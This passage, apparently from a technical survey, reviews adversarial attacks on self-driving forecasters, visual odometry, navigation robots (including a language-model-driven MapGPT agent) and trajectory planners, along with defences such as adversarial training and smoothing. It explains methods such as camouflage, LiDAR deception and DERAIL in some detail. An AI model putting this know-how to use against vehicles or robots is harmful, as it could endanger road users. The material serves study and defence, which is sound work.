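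**SA-Attack** adapts the altered path to the car's speed and joins it smoothly to the path the car takes next. Yin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SA-Attack*, first use PGD from 20 random starts to find positions within 1 m of the true ones that mislead the model, without requiring that a car could drive through them. A simulated car then follows these points as closely as its steering allows. It aims at a point ahead on the path, and if that point lies at a distance $d$ and a sideways offset $h$, it steers for the curvature

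$$\kappa=\frac{2h}{d^2}$$

Yin and colleagues set $d$ to twice the average speed $v$, which gives a lookahead of two seconds. The curvature then requires a sideways acceleration of $v^2\kappa=h/2$, regardless of speed. An offset of 1 m means 0.5 m/s² at both 5 m/s and 15 m/s, whereas a fixed set of position changes would not suit slow and fast cars equally well. The curvature changes gradually because a real car's steering can't change instantly. The car also steers toward the first true position after the altered stretch, so it returns smoothly to its original course.

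SA-Attack kept peak acceleration below 1.8 m/s² in all scenarios. In Yin and colleagues' version of the earlier attack, about 10% of the paths exceeded 6 m/s², a typical limit for an ordinary car. SA-Attack still raised the displacement errors of Trajectron++ on nuScenes more than the earlier attack did. Across the five combinations of model and data, Yin and colleagues report an average increase of 120%. They pool the errors before computing this figure, whereas averaging the five separate percentages gives 159%, so comparing headline percentages across studies requires knowing how each was averaged.

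In *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models*, Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) alter the attacking car's future path as well as its past. A forecast's error is measured against what the car does next, which the attacker also controls. Their attack raised both prediction errors and collision rates. Some forecasts looked safe but missed a potential collision.

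### A search that needs only yes or no

In *DTP-Attack*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) choose a harm in advance and search for the smallest perturbation that causes it, much as Hefny and colleagues searched for the mildest fog that makes a SLAM system fail.

The attacker first sets a threshold, such as an average forecast deviation of 2 m to the left. The program then tries random changes to the history until one exceeds the threshold. From there it alternates two kinds of step:

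- A sideways step keeps the path about as far from the original history as before, and tests whether it still exceeds the threshold.
- A forward step moves the path closer to the original, and the program keeps it only if the attack still works.

The program reduces the step sizes when steps fail, and stops when it can get no closer or reaches its query limit. It uses no gradients and does not enforce vehicle limits during the search, but a result counts as a success only if it also satisfies a vehicle model.

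Li and colleagues call the attack decision-based because the search uses only a yes-or-no answer. A forecaster outputs coordinates, so in their experiments the program calculates this answer by comparing the full forecast with the car's true future path. An attacker on the road would not see the forecast and would have to infer the answer from the victim's behaviour, such as whether it brakes. The search allows up to 1,000 queries per scenario, so it suits an attacker with a copy of the system better than one in traffic.

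Attacks that imitate a turn, acceleration or braking, with thresholds of 2 m sideways and 3 m along the road, succeeded 76% to 81% of the time against GRIP++ and Trajectron++ without a map. They succeeded 41% of the time against Trajectron++ with a map, which is better evidence that a map helps than the displacement errors of Zhang and colleagues. Attacks on accuracy raised the average displacement error by factors of 1.9 to 4.2. These factors partly reflect the chosen thresholds, because the search is designed to stop near them. On nuScenes, for example, the threshold was 7.5 m, and the errors under attack were 8.27 m for GRIP++ and 8.15 m for Trajectron++ without a map.

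Li and colleagues describe the perturbations as smaller than 0.45 m, but this figure is a mean squared error given in metres. If the unit should be square metres, the typical change is up to 0.67 m. Either way, the figure is an average, whereas the 1 m limit of Zhang and colleagues applies to every position. The comparison with other black-box attacks favours DTP-Attack, because the others had to stay within perturbation bounds already known to be sufficient for DTP-Attack. Li and colleagues also claim that earlier attacks can't imitate a manoeuvre, although the directional losses from 2022 were designed for that purpose.

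### How a false history can arise in the sensors

The attacks described so far require someone to drive a precise path, but a forecaster can also receive a false history of a car that drives normally or doesn't move. A detector draws a box around each vehicle in the sensor data, a tracker links the boxes over time, and the forecaster uses the linked boxes as the vehicle's motion history. If the boxes shift from frame to frame in ways that don't match the vehicle's motion, that history includes false movement.

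*A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on the predicted trajectory of a parked car through LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. Objects near the car change the pattern of measured points, so the detector still finds the car but misjudges its position or heading. The position errors were mostly within 1 m along each axis.

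If the parked car's newest box is 0.5 m nearer the road than its box from half a second earlier, the constant-velocity forecaster infers a speed of 1 m/s and predicts that in six seconds the car will be 6.5 m from its true position. If that forecast crosses the self-driving car's planned trajectory, the planner may brake or change lanes to avoid the parked car.

Lou and colleagues tested which of five input positions matters most by attacking them one at a time. They measured the average distance between the parked car's forecast path and the self-driving car's planned trajectory. On clean data, this distance was 6.3 m for both AgentFormer and Trajectron++. For AgentFormer, attacking the oldest position reduced it to 5.9 m, while attacking the newest reduced it to 3.9 m. For Trajectron++, attacking the newest position reduced it to 2.7 m. The newest position matters more partly because models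 such as AgentFormer express the whole history relative to it, so an error there affects every coordinate.

The attack therefore concentrates on the moment when the self-driving car reaches a chosen point on the road. Detection and tracking include steps without useful gradients, so Lou and colleagues first use PGD to find a false position and heading that would mislead the forecaster, then look for a physical arrangement of objects that makes the detector err in roughly that way. They base the limit on the perturbation on the detection errors such objects actually cause, which is better justified than using a fixed number of metres.

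The loss is the distance between the forecast and the planned trajectory, so it doesn't reward errors that point away from the robot. The selection criterion is stricter, and the program keeps a perturbation only if the two vehicles' outlines would intersect. Lou and colleagues report a collision rate of up to 63% on nuScenes, and the attack also worked against a real test car.

In *Enduring, Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2025) optimise the attack over several frames, arguing that an error at a single point is brief and easy to filter out. A tracker that smooths positions over time could average out a single jump but would have more trouble with a steady false drift. The optimisation uses three losses, which compare the positions, direction and overall shape of the detected errors with those of a target path. They say the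 method also depends less on the exact attack point and the properties of the object.

**Camouflage that looks different from different angles** can produce such a drift in a camera-based system. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a fixed pattern covers parts of a vehicle's body. As a self-driving car approaches, its cameras see the pattern from a changing angle, and the vehicle's detected 3D box shifts a little further in each frame. This attack relies on the pattern's effect changing with the angle, whereas other patch attacks aim for the same effect from every angle.

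In one example, the box was displaced by 0.31, 0.63 and 0.91 m in three successive frames. The tracker output this as sideways movement, and the forecast shifted by an average of 2.82 m, coming within 0.18 m of the self-driving car's planned trajectory. The planner then made the car brake hard, although the other vehicle had not moved towards the car's lane.

The attack's effect depends on how steadily the shift grows as well as on its size. The full optimisation loss includes a term that rewards equal increases from frame to frame. When Ju and colleagues removed this term, the box still moved by 0.51 m in the third frame, compared with 0.68 m with the term included. But the share of cases with hard braking (at least 3 m/s²) fell from 57.5% to 26.7% with one combination of tracker, forecaster and planner, and from 65.0% to 41.7% with another.

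Without the term that pushes the box in the chosen direction, the attack moved the box by only 0.12 m, yet the planners still braked hard in 15.8% and 23.3% of cases. Small shifts may be enough in some scenes, or perhaps the planners would have braked anyway. A braking rate without the camouflage would distinguish these explanations, but the main results do not include one.

All the tests used recorded nuScenes images with the camouflage rendered onto a vehicle, so they don't include any effectiveness lost when the camouflage is printed and filmed. Ju and colleagues also selected scenes in which the vehicle was close to the robot's future path and the viewing angle changed enough, so their success rates are for situations that favour the attack rather than for ordinary traffic.

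### Fitted to one scene or tested on new ones

The studies differ in what they held out when they tested their perturbations:

| Study | Data used to fit the perturbation | Data used to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | One scenario at a time | The same scenario |
| Cao and colleagues | One scene at a time | The same scene |
| Yin and colleagues | One scenario at a time | The same scenario |
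| Li and colleagues | One scenario at a time | The same scenario |
| Lou and colleagues | One scene, with a range of speeds | The same scene, at 0.5 to 1.5 times the recorded speed |
| Ju and colleagues, two largest groups | Four fifths of the scenarios | The remaining fifth |
| Ju and colleagues, other groups | The scenarios in the group | The same scenarios |

Being fitted to one scene limits a driven path less than a patch on a wall, because the attacker can observe the traffic and compute a new path each time. However, that computation requires the other vehicles' future positions. Zhang and colleagues tested whether forecasts could replace the true positions, using GRIP++ on 75 Apolloscape scenarios. The resulting errors were 95% as large as those obtained with the true paths. The test reduces what the attacker must know about one scenario, but doesn't show that the same perturbation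 would work in another.

Camouflage and objects near a parked car have to be in place before the victim arrives, so testing on new data matters more for them. Lou and colleagues found that an arrangement of objects fitted to one speed could fail at another, so they average the loss over many speeds. Their test shows robustness to changes in speed, but it doesn't show whether the attack would work on a different street.

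Ju and colleagues ran the only test in the table that used unseen scenarios. They used five-fold cross-validation within two groups, SUVs and saloon cars travelling in the same direction ahead and to the right of the robot. Across three detectors, the camouflage caused hard braking in an average of 55.3% of unseen cases with one downstream system and 62.2% with the other. The highest rate was 66.7%.

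The 87.5% in their abstract comes from one group of eight scenarios, where they fitted and tested the camouflage on the same scenarios and it succeeded in seven. The average across all ten such groups was 75.6%. The difference from the cross-validated results suggests some over-fitting, but the groups also contain different vehicles and directions of travel.

The displacement, measured on 15 held-out scenarios, became stable only when the optimisation used about 35 to 40 training scenarios. A camouflage made for one type of vehicle still moved the box by about 0.35 m on the other type, but changing the detector greatly reduced the effect. A camouflage that moved the box by 0.43 to 0.68 m in the third frame on the detector it was optimised for moved it by at most 0.13 m on another, so an attacker would need to know which detector the car uses or have a close copy of it.

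## What happens when a robot steers by the attacked output

In a closed loop, a wrong estimate changes the robot's path and therefore the images it captures next, so the error measured on recorded images doesn't determine the harm. Depending on what the robot steers by, its controller may correct the error or make the robot drift further and further off course.

### From a wrong estimate to a wrong path

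Suppose a robot has to follow a straight line using VO. Its real sideways distance from the line is $y_t$, and VO estimates it as $\hat y_t$. At each step the controller moves the robot back towards the line by a fraction $k$ of the estimated distance. If a patch adds a false sideways motion $b$ to every estimate, then

$$\hat y_{t+1}=\hat y_t-k\hat y_t+b,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t-k\hat y_t$$

The estimate settles at $b/k$, where the controller's corrections cancel the false motion. From then on, each correction moves the robot by $b$ in the opposite direction. With $k=0.1$ and $b=1$ cm, the estimated position stays 10 cm from the line, but at 30 frames per second the robot has drifted about 3 m after ten seconds. The controller can't detect this, because the estimate is its only information about position. When the patch goes out of view, the drift stops, but the robot doesn't return to the line.

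A robot that steers relative to a visible landmark recovers better. If it measures its distance from a painted line in each image, and a patch shifts every measurement by 10 cm, the robot settles 10 cm to one side of the line and returns to it once the patch is out of view.

The harm also depends on the surroundings. An error of 3 m may not matter over an open field, but an error of 30 cm can cause a collision in a doorway. The direction of the error matters too, as it does for forecasts of other vehicles. A patch that makes a robot veer away from a wall increases the position error but makes a collision less likely.

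### The closed-loop test of visual odometry

Nemcovsky and colleagues ran closed-loop tests of their finished patches in the rendered street scene. At each step, a simple path follower computes a motion towards the target at a set cruising speed, the drone makes that motion, and TartanVO estimates the motion from the views before and after. The accumulated estimates then serve as the drone's position for the next step.

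The test consisted of ten flights, each from a different starting point to a random target near the patch. Each flight covered 45 m in 270 frames, whereas the searches that produced the patches used 10 m flights. The test used only simulation because the real indoor footage was recorded in advance.

With the best patch, the average error was 71% of the distance travelled. This was 1.12 times the error without the patch, which must have been about 63%. In metres, the estimate was off by about 32 m with the patch and 28.5 m without it. The patch added about 8 percentage points to the error, compared with 35 points on the held-out 10 m flights.

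The black board in the "clean" scene may explain much of the high clean error, even more so than on the shorter flights. Within about 18 m, the board is wider than the camera's view, so a drone flying straight at it would see only black towards the end of its flight. At that range, an optimised patch might even help by adding texture.

An attack can also add less error when the clean error is already high, since even steps in random directions produce an error of only about 100%. The search never used views from close to the wall, and a drone that strays far enough may lose sight of the patch. The test changed the length of the flights and closed the loop at the same time, so it can't show whether the feedback itself strengthened or weakened the attack. Running the same patches on fixed 45 m flights would separate the two effects.

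A ratio of 1.12 over ten flights is weak evidence of an effect. If the error added by the patch had a standard deviation of 20 points between flights, the average over ten flights would have a standard error of about 6 points, nearly as large as the difference. The 71% is also the best result from four combinations of loss and selection criterion. The same combination did best on the rendered held-out flights, which is some evidence of a real effect, but this had a one-in-four chance of happening by luck.

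Nemcovsky and colleagues conclude that a patch could push an autonomous system onto a collision course. Their closed-loop test doesn't establish this, because they report neither collisions nor the drone's distance from obstacles. The optimisation loss rewards error in any direction, so the patch has no particular tendency to steer the drone into obstacles. Even without an attack, the drone's position estimate is 28 m off, which could also cause a collision. The claim is plausible, but testing it would require a visual odometry system that can complete the flight on clean images, and a count of collisions with and without the patch.

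### Optimising for a failed journey

An attacker can include the robot's reactions in the search for effective noise. *Consistent Attack* (Ying, Qiaoben and colleagues, 2023) did this for simulated robots that had learned to reach a given point indoors. The attack adds the same noise to every camera frame and uses white-box access to the robot's policy, the network that gives each possible action a probability.

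The ordinary way to make universal noise is to record frames from normal runs and reduce the probability of the action the policy prefers in each one. But once the noise causes a wrong turn, the robot sees places that don't appear in those recordings. Ying and colleagues therefore minimise the total reward $J$ that the robot collects while the noise is present. With $s$ for the robot's view, $a$ for its action, $\pi$ for the policy, $\delta$ for the noise and $\gamma$ for the factor that discounts later rewards, the gradient is

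$$\nabla_\delta J=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E\big[Q_\delta(s,a)\,\nabla_\delta\log\pi(a\mid s+\delta)\big]$$

$Q_\delta$ is the reward the robot can still expect after taking that action, with the noise present throughout. The average covers the views that arise under the noise, so after each update the program runs the robot again with the new noise and collects new frames. It then makes actions that led to high rewards less likely.

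The "Reward" version of the attack estimates $Q_\delta$ from the rewards in each run. The "Trajectory" version uses only whether the robot arrived. It gives a weight of $\gamma^n$ to an action taken $n$ steps before arrival, and zero to every action in a failed run. This is simpler, but if every run in a batch fails, all the weights are zero and the batch provides no search direction.

The table gives the share of journeys the robots completed in three sets of simulated buildings, with noise computed from only five runs. They used either a colour camera or a depth sensor.

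| Buildings and sensor | No attack | Ordinary universal noise | Reward version | Trajectory version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat-test, colour | 52% | 13% | 16% | 5% |
| Habitat-test, depth | 93% | 48% | 49% | 49% |
| Gibson, colour | 83% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| Gibson, depth | 92% | 44% | 9% | 5% |
| MP3D, colour | 51% | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| MP3D, depth | 80% | 4% | 2% | 1% |

Accounting for the robot's reactions made a large difference with the depth sensor in Gibson but little in most other cases, often because the ordinary noise already stopped nearly every journey. More data helped the Reward version. With 15 runs instead of five, it cut success on Habitat-test with the depth sensor to 16%, compared with 49% under ordinary noise. The results don't include random noise of the same strength, so it is unclear how much of the damage requires optimisation.

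*AdvNav* (Li and Jiang, 2026) presents a gradient-free attack on robots that follow written instructions through simulated buildings. The attack covers the whole image with a smooth, haze-like pattern that stays the same throughout a journey. A genetic search tries ten patterns per round for up to 20 rounds, combining and slightly altering the most harmful ones.

Whether the robot arrives gives such a search little guidance, because many small changes to the pattern leave the outcome the same. Li and Jiang therefore also score the individual decisions. If $z_t^{\text{opt}}$ is the probability of the correct move at step $t$ and $z_t^{\text{sec}}$ that of the most likely wrong one, the score is

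$$\mathcal R=\sum_t\left(z_t^{\text{sec}}-z_t^{\text{opt}}\right)$$

Suppose a pattern lowers the probability of the correct move from 0.9 to 0.6 and raises that of the wrong move from 0.1 to 0.4. The robot still goes the right way, but that step's score rises from −0.8 to −0.2, so the search can measure progress. In a comparison of feedback signals, this score alone gave an attack success rate of 45.7%, compared with 30.9% for a score based on the whole journey and 47.9% for both together. A random search reached 23.4%.

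Although the attack is black-box, it needs the correct route and the probabilities of the robot's possible moves. An attacker watching from outside would have neither. The search also fits a separate pattern to each instruction and tests it on that same instruction, so the results don't show whether one pattern would work on new journeys.

The attack counts as successful when the robot completes an instruction on clean images but fails under attack. The success rate was 49.7% against HAMT, a transformer trained for this task. Against MapGPT, which uses a general-purpose language model to choose its moves, the rate was 66.0% with Qwen3-VL and 87.3% with GPT-4V. The HAMT test covered 2,349 instructions, and the MapGPT tests covered 165. HAMT stopped an average of 6.05 m from its goal under attack, compared with 3.94 m without it.

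The MapGPT figures may include some failures that the attack didn't cause. A language model can respond differently to the same input, and the search may run one instruction up to 200 times. If MapGPT had a 1% chance of failing on each run, it would have an 87% chance of failing at least once in 200 runs. Its performance on clean images appears to have varied. The published rates for Qwen3-VL correspond to 107 instructions completed on clean images in the test of brightness changes, but 97 in the test of random noise. However, a search over positions for a black mask was allowed the same number of runs and succeeded in only 17.8% of cases with Qwen3-VL and 27.4% with GPT-4V. Chance failures alone are therefore unlikely to explain the attack's success rates of 66% and 87%.

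### Hiding a target or inventing one

An attack can also target a robot's perception of the object it is heading for. Chen, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation*, put patches on household objects that a simulated robot had to find. The robot recognises objects with Mask R-CNN, an object detector. The attack uses PGD to maximise the detector's training loss, which has no term for the robot's route. It averages over viewpoints around the object so that the patch works from many sides. A second stage adjusts the patch's transparency at each point to make it less conspicuous.

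The detector failed on a television in 98% of the tested views with the patch, compared with 19% without it. The robot's success rate fell much less, from 100% to 60%. A moving robot views the television many times and may need to detect it only once. If each view independently had a 2% chance of a detection, the robot would have about a 60% chance of detecting the television at least once in 45 views. Neighbouring views aren't independent, so this is only an illustration.

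Route lengths support this explanation. The study also reports success weighted by path length, which multiplies each success by the shortest possible distance divided by the distance travelled. Dividing this score by the success rate gives the average efficiency of the successful journeys. For the television, it fell from 63% to 25%, so the robots that arrived took long detours.

Switching renderers may also have weakened the patch. Chen and colleagues optimised it in one renderer and tested the robot in another, Habitat-Sim, which can't display transparent materials correctly.

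In simulation, the average success rate across six kinds of object fell from 94.9% to 72.5%, though it didn't change for beds. The study describes 100 episodes for each kind of object, but some of its percentages are impossible with that number. The figures for the plant, 93.75% and 62.5%, would fit 15 and 10 successes out of 16. The results for individual objects may therefore rest on few episodes.

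The attack in *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* is meant to control where a real drone flies. The attacked drone is very small and follows a person. Its network, PULP-Frontnet, estimates the person's position from a greyscale image, and the controller moves the drone to keep the person in the centre of the view. A second drone carries printed patches that make the network output a false position the attacker chooses.

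The researchers had white-box access to the network. They optimised the patches together with their size and position in the victim's image, using the distance between the network's output and the chosen false position as the loss. During a flight, the attacker's program works in a loop of its own:

1. It calculates where the victim would fly in response to each available false position.
2. It picks the one that would bring the victim closest to the path the attacker wants.
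3. It moves and turns the second drone so that the right patch appears at the right place and size in the victim's camera.

This lets the attacker correct the victim's deviations from the desired path, which a patch on a wall can't do. It also requires the attacker to know the victim's position throughout.

In the physical flights, the researchers wanted the victim to follow a smooth curve reaching at most 0.5 m to either side. The table gives the victim's average distance from that curve.

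| In the flight space with the victim | Average distance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Person only | 0.57 m | 0.25 m |
| Attacking drone only | 0.47 m | 0.24 m |
| Person and attacking drone | 0.34 m | 0.22 m |

These figures are modest evidence that the attack controlled the victim drone. If the curve was a sine wave, a drone hovering at its centre would have had an average error of 0.32 m. The researchers say that in the flight with both the patch and a person, the person distracted the victim in the second half, and the person's route happened to reduce the error. They attribute the generally high errors to air resistance on the patch, which slowed the attacking drone. They also report that the patch distracted the victim from the person, but no flight tested an ordinary picture on the second drone for comparison.

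The experiment is still the only one in this group in which a physical robot reacts to printed patches. Unlike a robot that relies on VO, this robot can resume following the person as soon as the patch stops working.

### Attacking the choice between planned paths

Some driving systems output a planned trajectory directly from camera images. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) describes DERAIL, an attack on a common type of these planners. This type of planner uses a neural network to score a fixed set of candidate paths given the current images, then returns the highest-scoring path.

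This scoring stage can turn a small change in scores into a large change in the chosen path. Suppose a path that stays behind the car in front scores 2.10, and one that drives into it scores 2.00. A perturbation that lowers the first score by 0.06 and raises the second by 0.06 makes the planner choose the second path. The four planners in the study have no later step that checks the chosen path against the positions of other cars or the edge of the road.

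Bouzidi and colleagues support this with a bound. If a change of size $\|\Delta Z\|$ in the network's internal description of the scene can alter each score by at most $L\|\Delta Z\|$, and the safe path leads by a margin $m$, a switch requires

$$2L\,\|\Delta Z\|>m$$

They call this condition sufficient for a switch, but their argument shows only that it is necessary. A smaller change can't reverse the choice, and a larger one may or may not. The evidence for the weakness therefore comes from the experiments.

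Picking the highest score gives no useful gradient, so the attack replaces the chosen path with an average of all the candidates, weighted by their scores. It then maximises a weighted sum of three terms. With $x_t$ and $y_t$ for the forward and sideways positions on that average path and $\Delta_t$ for the distance between successive points, they are

$$\mathcal L_{\text{aggr}}=\frac1T\sum_t x_t-\gamma\sum_t|y_t|,\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{bound}}=\frac1T\sum_t|y_t|+\mu\max_t|y_t|,$$
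$$\mathcal L_{\text{brake}}=-\frac1{T-1}\sum_t\Delta_t+\lambda\sum_t(\Delta_t-\Delta_{t-1})^2$$

The first term rewards driving fast and straight ahead, the second rewards moving sideways, and the third, the braking term, rewards slow, jerky motion. None of them uses the positions of other cars or the road, so a collision occurs only if something is in the way. The first and third terms also conflict, because the third penalises forward progress. Without the braking term, the collision rate rose for three of the four planners.

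The attack maximises a quantity based on a weighted average of the candidate paths, and this average can also differ from the path the planner selects. If one candidate swerves left and another swerves right by the same amount, their average goes straight, although the car would never drive that path.

The tests used NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. In the main attack, PGD fits noise to each front-camera image in 20 updates, changing each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The attacker needs white-box access to the planner and control of the camera feed.

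In the patch version, the attacker optimises one picture over many scenes, rotating, shifting and resizing it at random during the search. Software pastes the picture onto nearby vehicles in the images, covering half of each vehicle's bounding box, so the test did not involve a printed patch. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the planned path led to a collision that was the robot car's fault.

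| Planner | Candidate paths | Noise fitted to each image: clean → attacked | Patch: clean → random → optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 20 | 1.0% → 38.4% | 1.3% → 2.2% → 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 4,096 | 11.3% → 50.7% | 9.3% → 9.2% → 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 8,192 | 9.5% → 45.0% | 2.6% → 2.6% → 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 16,384 | 7.9% → 25.8% | 0.7% → 0.7% → 2.9% |

The patch did much less harm than the noise, as expected of a single picture that has to work in many scenes. It still raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate about tenfold, while a random patch had little effect. The optimised patch raised GTRS-DP's rate by only 1.4 points. Bouzidi and colleagues argue that large sets of candidate paths contain many dangerous ones that score close to the best. But the planner with the most candidates had the lowest collision rate under both attacks, perhaps because it also scores each path for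 safety.

The study reports a 100% "attack success rate" for the noise on all four planners. This rate is a poor measure of harm, because random patches scored between 42% and 55% while hardly changing the collision rate. The measure apparently counts even slight falls in the driving score as successes.

The choice of loss made a clear difference. An earlier attack, DP-Attacker, maximises the planner's own training loss. With the same limit on the noise, it produced collision rates of 21.0% for DiffusionDrive and 7.5% for GTRS-Dense, which was slightly below GTRS-Dense's rate without an attack. On two recorded drives, the gradients of the DERAIL loss partly aligned with those of a separate loss built to cause collisions, with average cosines of 0.35 and 0.50. The averages for DP-Attacker were close to zero.

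These collision rates, however, are for plans made from recorded images. NAVSIM works out where each plan would lead without giving the planner new images along the way. A real car would replan several times a second, so one bad plan might affect it only briefly. If the attack succeeded in frame after frame, though, each new plan could take the car further off course. Which of these happens depends on how often the attack works from the positions the car actually reaches, and that can't be measured from recorded images.

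## Defences and how they hold up

A defence can look strong only because it was tested with an attack designed for an undefended model. An attacker who knows about the defence can optimise the patch using gradients computed through both the defence and the model. If a step in the defence, such as a threshold, has no useful gradient, the attacker can run it normally and use a smooth approximation only to compute the gradient. A fair test therefore uses an attack adapted to the defence. It also reports the error on clean data, since a robot is rarely under attack.

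### Training the model on perturbed data

The simplest change to a forecaster's training is data augmentation. Zhang and colleagues added random perturbations to some of the training trajectories, within the same physical limits as their attack. This lowered Trajectron++'s error under attack by 24%, but the benefit varied between models.

Random perturbations are rarely the most harmful ones. Adversarial training uses optimised perturbations instead. With $\theta$ for the model's weights, $X$ for the observed history, $Y$ for the true future and $\delta$ for the perturbation, it solves

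$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ L_\theta(X+\delta,\,Y)$$

At each training step, an attack searches for a harmful $\delta$, and the program then adjusts the weights to reduce the resulting error.

*Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* introduces RobustTraj, which adapts adversarial training to forecasters that draw random numbers to produce several possible futures. This randomness obscures the gradient and weakens the attacks used in training, so RobustTraj replaces the random draw with its most likely value during the attack. The training loss also includes the error on clean data and a penalty on changes to the model's internal summary of the history. A vehicle model generates extra training trajectories.

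The table gives the average displacement error of AgentFormer on nuScenes, using the best of five forecasts. A separate defended model was trained for each attack limit, so the defence has two error values on clean data.

| Defence | Clean | Attack up to 0.5 m | Attack up to 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.86 m | 5.09 m | 8.57 m |
| Augmentation and smoothing (Zhang and colleagues) | 2.17, 2.13 m | 4.14 m | 6.62 m |
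| Plain adversarial training | 2.52, 2.56 m | 3.81 m | 6.81 m |
| RobustTraj | 1.91, 1.95 m | 2.73 m | 2.86 m |

At the 0.5 m limit, RobustTraj lowered the error under attack by 46%. It raised the error on unattacked data by about 3%, compared with 35% for plain adversarial training. In a test with a planner, attacks caused ten collisions when the planner used the ordinary model and none when it used RobustTraj.

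The test attack took the defence into account, since it ran 20 PGD steps on the defended model, compared with two in training. But the error under attack hardly rose when the limit doubled. Training a separate model for each limit may explain this, though a gradient search that got stuck would give the same result. A gradient-free attack, such as the particle swarm search of Zhang and colleagues, would help rule out a stuck search.

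The closest evidence on defences against image patches comes from depth estimation. In *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks*, Cheng, Han and colleagues (2024) digitally place pictures of objects such as cars into street scenes at varying distances and angles. They perturb the pictures to mislead the depth network, then train the network to resist them. With a tenth of an object's area perturbed, this training reduced the average depth error from 6.08 m to 0.25 m, and they report little loss of accuracy on clean images.

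Their training also updates a network that estimates camera motion, but that network receives only unperturbed street scenes, without the inserted object. The results therefore don't show that the same training would make visual odometry more robust. To protect visual odometry, the training would have to put the patch into both frames and penalise the error in the estimated motion.

### Smoothing trajectories before the forecast

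Attacked histories often contain frequent changes in acceleration, which smoothing reduces. For example, a smoother might replace each position with the average of itself and its two neighbours, and the newest position with the average of the last two. The constant-velocity forecaster from the earlier example would then estimate a steadily moving car's speed at half its true value, so it has to be refitted to smoothed data.

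Once refitted, the predictor is less sensitive to the newest position. If an attacker shifts only that position by $\delta$, the forecast 12 steps ahead moves by $4.7\,\delta$, compared with $13\,\delta$ without smoothing. An attacker who knows about the smoothing and can shift every position by up to $\delta$ can move the forecast by $17.7\,\delta$, compared with $25\,\delta$ without smoothing. If limits on acceleration are ignored, smoothing removes 64% of the first attack's effect but only 29% of the second's.

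Zhang and colleagues tested their defences on Apolloscape against an attacker with full knowledge of them, whose gradients ran through the smoother.

| Defence | Error under attack | Clean error |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing in use only | −13% | +28% |
| Smoothing in use, only for suspicious trajectories | −12% | +6% |
| Augmentation and smoothing in training, smoothing in use | −26% | +11% |

The best reduction is given as 28% in the paper's introduction but 26% in its results section. In the false lane change described earlier, the defence reduced the planner's required braking from 12 to 6 m/s².

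The second defence flags a trajectory when the variance of its acceleration is high. It caught 88% of attacked trajectories but also flagged 27% of normal ones, because ordinary drivers sometimes brake and accelerate abruptly. An attack that produces smoother paths, such as SA-Attack, might be harder for it to detect.

### Detecting and removing a patch

For images, a defence can look for a patch and remove it before the model runs. In *Detection Defenses*, Scheurer, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2023) tested two such methods on optical flow networks. Both divide the image into overlapping blocks of 16 × 16 pixels and mark blocks with unusually strong changes in brightness or colour, which are common in adversarial patches. Local Gradient Smoothing (LGS) then darkens the marked areas, while Inpainting with Laplacian Prior (ILP) fills them in from their surroundings.

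The attack adapted to these defences adds approximate gradients for steps that have no gradient, and a penalty on strong changes within the patch. The penalty favours smooth patterns that stay below the detector's threshold.

The table shows how much, in pixels, a patch changed the estimated flow outside its own area on KITTI driving images. RAFT is a newer flow network.

| Network | No defence, ordinary patch | LGS: ordinary → informed patch | ILP: ordinary → informed patch |
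|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 73.74 | 3.75 → 23.36 | 4.66 → 55.26 |
| PWC-Net | 2.17 | 3.34 → 4.13 | 3.29 → 4.25 |
| RAFT | 0.33 | 1.45 → 1.46 | 1.43 → 1.49 |

On FlowNetC, both defences seemed to work until the attacker took them into account. On PWC-Net and RAFT, they made the results worse even against an ordinary patch. They also raised the error on clean images. With LGS, it rose from 13.26 to 14.61 pixels for PWC-Net and from 0.63 to 1.42 pixels for RAFT.

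Scheurer and colleagues attribute the poor results on accurate networks to the defences' filters, which remove useful detail throughout clean images. When a patch has very strong contrast, the filter acts on the patch instead of the rest of the image, so the flow elsewhere changes and can even improve. A hand-made checkerboard that hardly affected the undefended networks changed the flow from PWC-Net with LGS by 3.40 pixels. The scores for defended networks therefore partly measure the damage the defence does to clean images, and a high score doesn't always mean that the flow under attack is wrong.

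This study tested only optical flow, so the consequences for visual odometry are an inference. On unattacked images, LGS raised the error of PWC-Net, TartanVO's flow network, by about 1.3 pixels, which is about how far a distant point shifts in the image when the simulated drone moves one step. Filtering could therefore spoil the motion estimate even without an attack, unless the pose network was also trained on filtered images.

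A reliable detector could still help considerably. Blackening the whole patch would restore the clean scene, which has a black board in the patch's place. TartanVO's error in that scene was 26%, compared with 80% when the patch was present. But an attacker who knew about the detector could probably make the patch smoother without weakening the attack much, because the camera loses much of the fine detail at a distance. Other VO models with an optical-flow stage may have the same problem, though the size of the effect would depend on how they use the flow.

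None of these studies tests a defence against a patch optimised to mislead visual odometry. Evidence from flow, depth and forecasting can suggest what to try, but it can't show how much of the odometry error a defence would remove.

### Guaranteed limits on a forecast

*Randomised smoothing* runs a model on many copies of the input with random noise added and combines the outputs. It can provide a certificate, which is a mathematical guarantee that covers every perturbation up to a given size, including those made by an informed attacker.

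Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, apply it to pedestrian forecasts. In one version, the forecast is the median of the outputs for each coordinate. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the perturbation $r$ has an overall size ($\ell_2$ norm) of at most $R$, then

$$q_{\Phi(-R/\sigma)}(X)\ \le\ \tilde f(X+r)\ \le\ q_{\Phi(R/\sigma)}(X)$$

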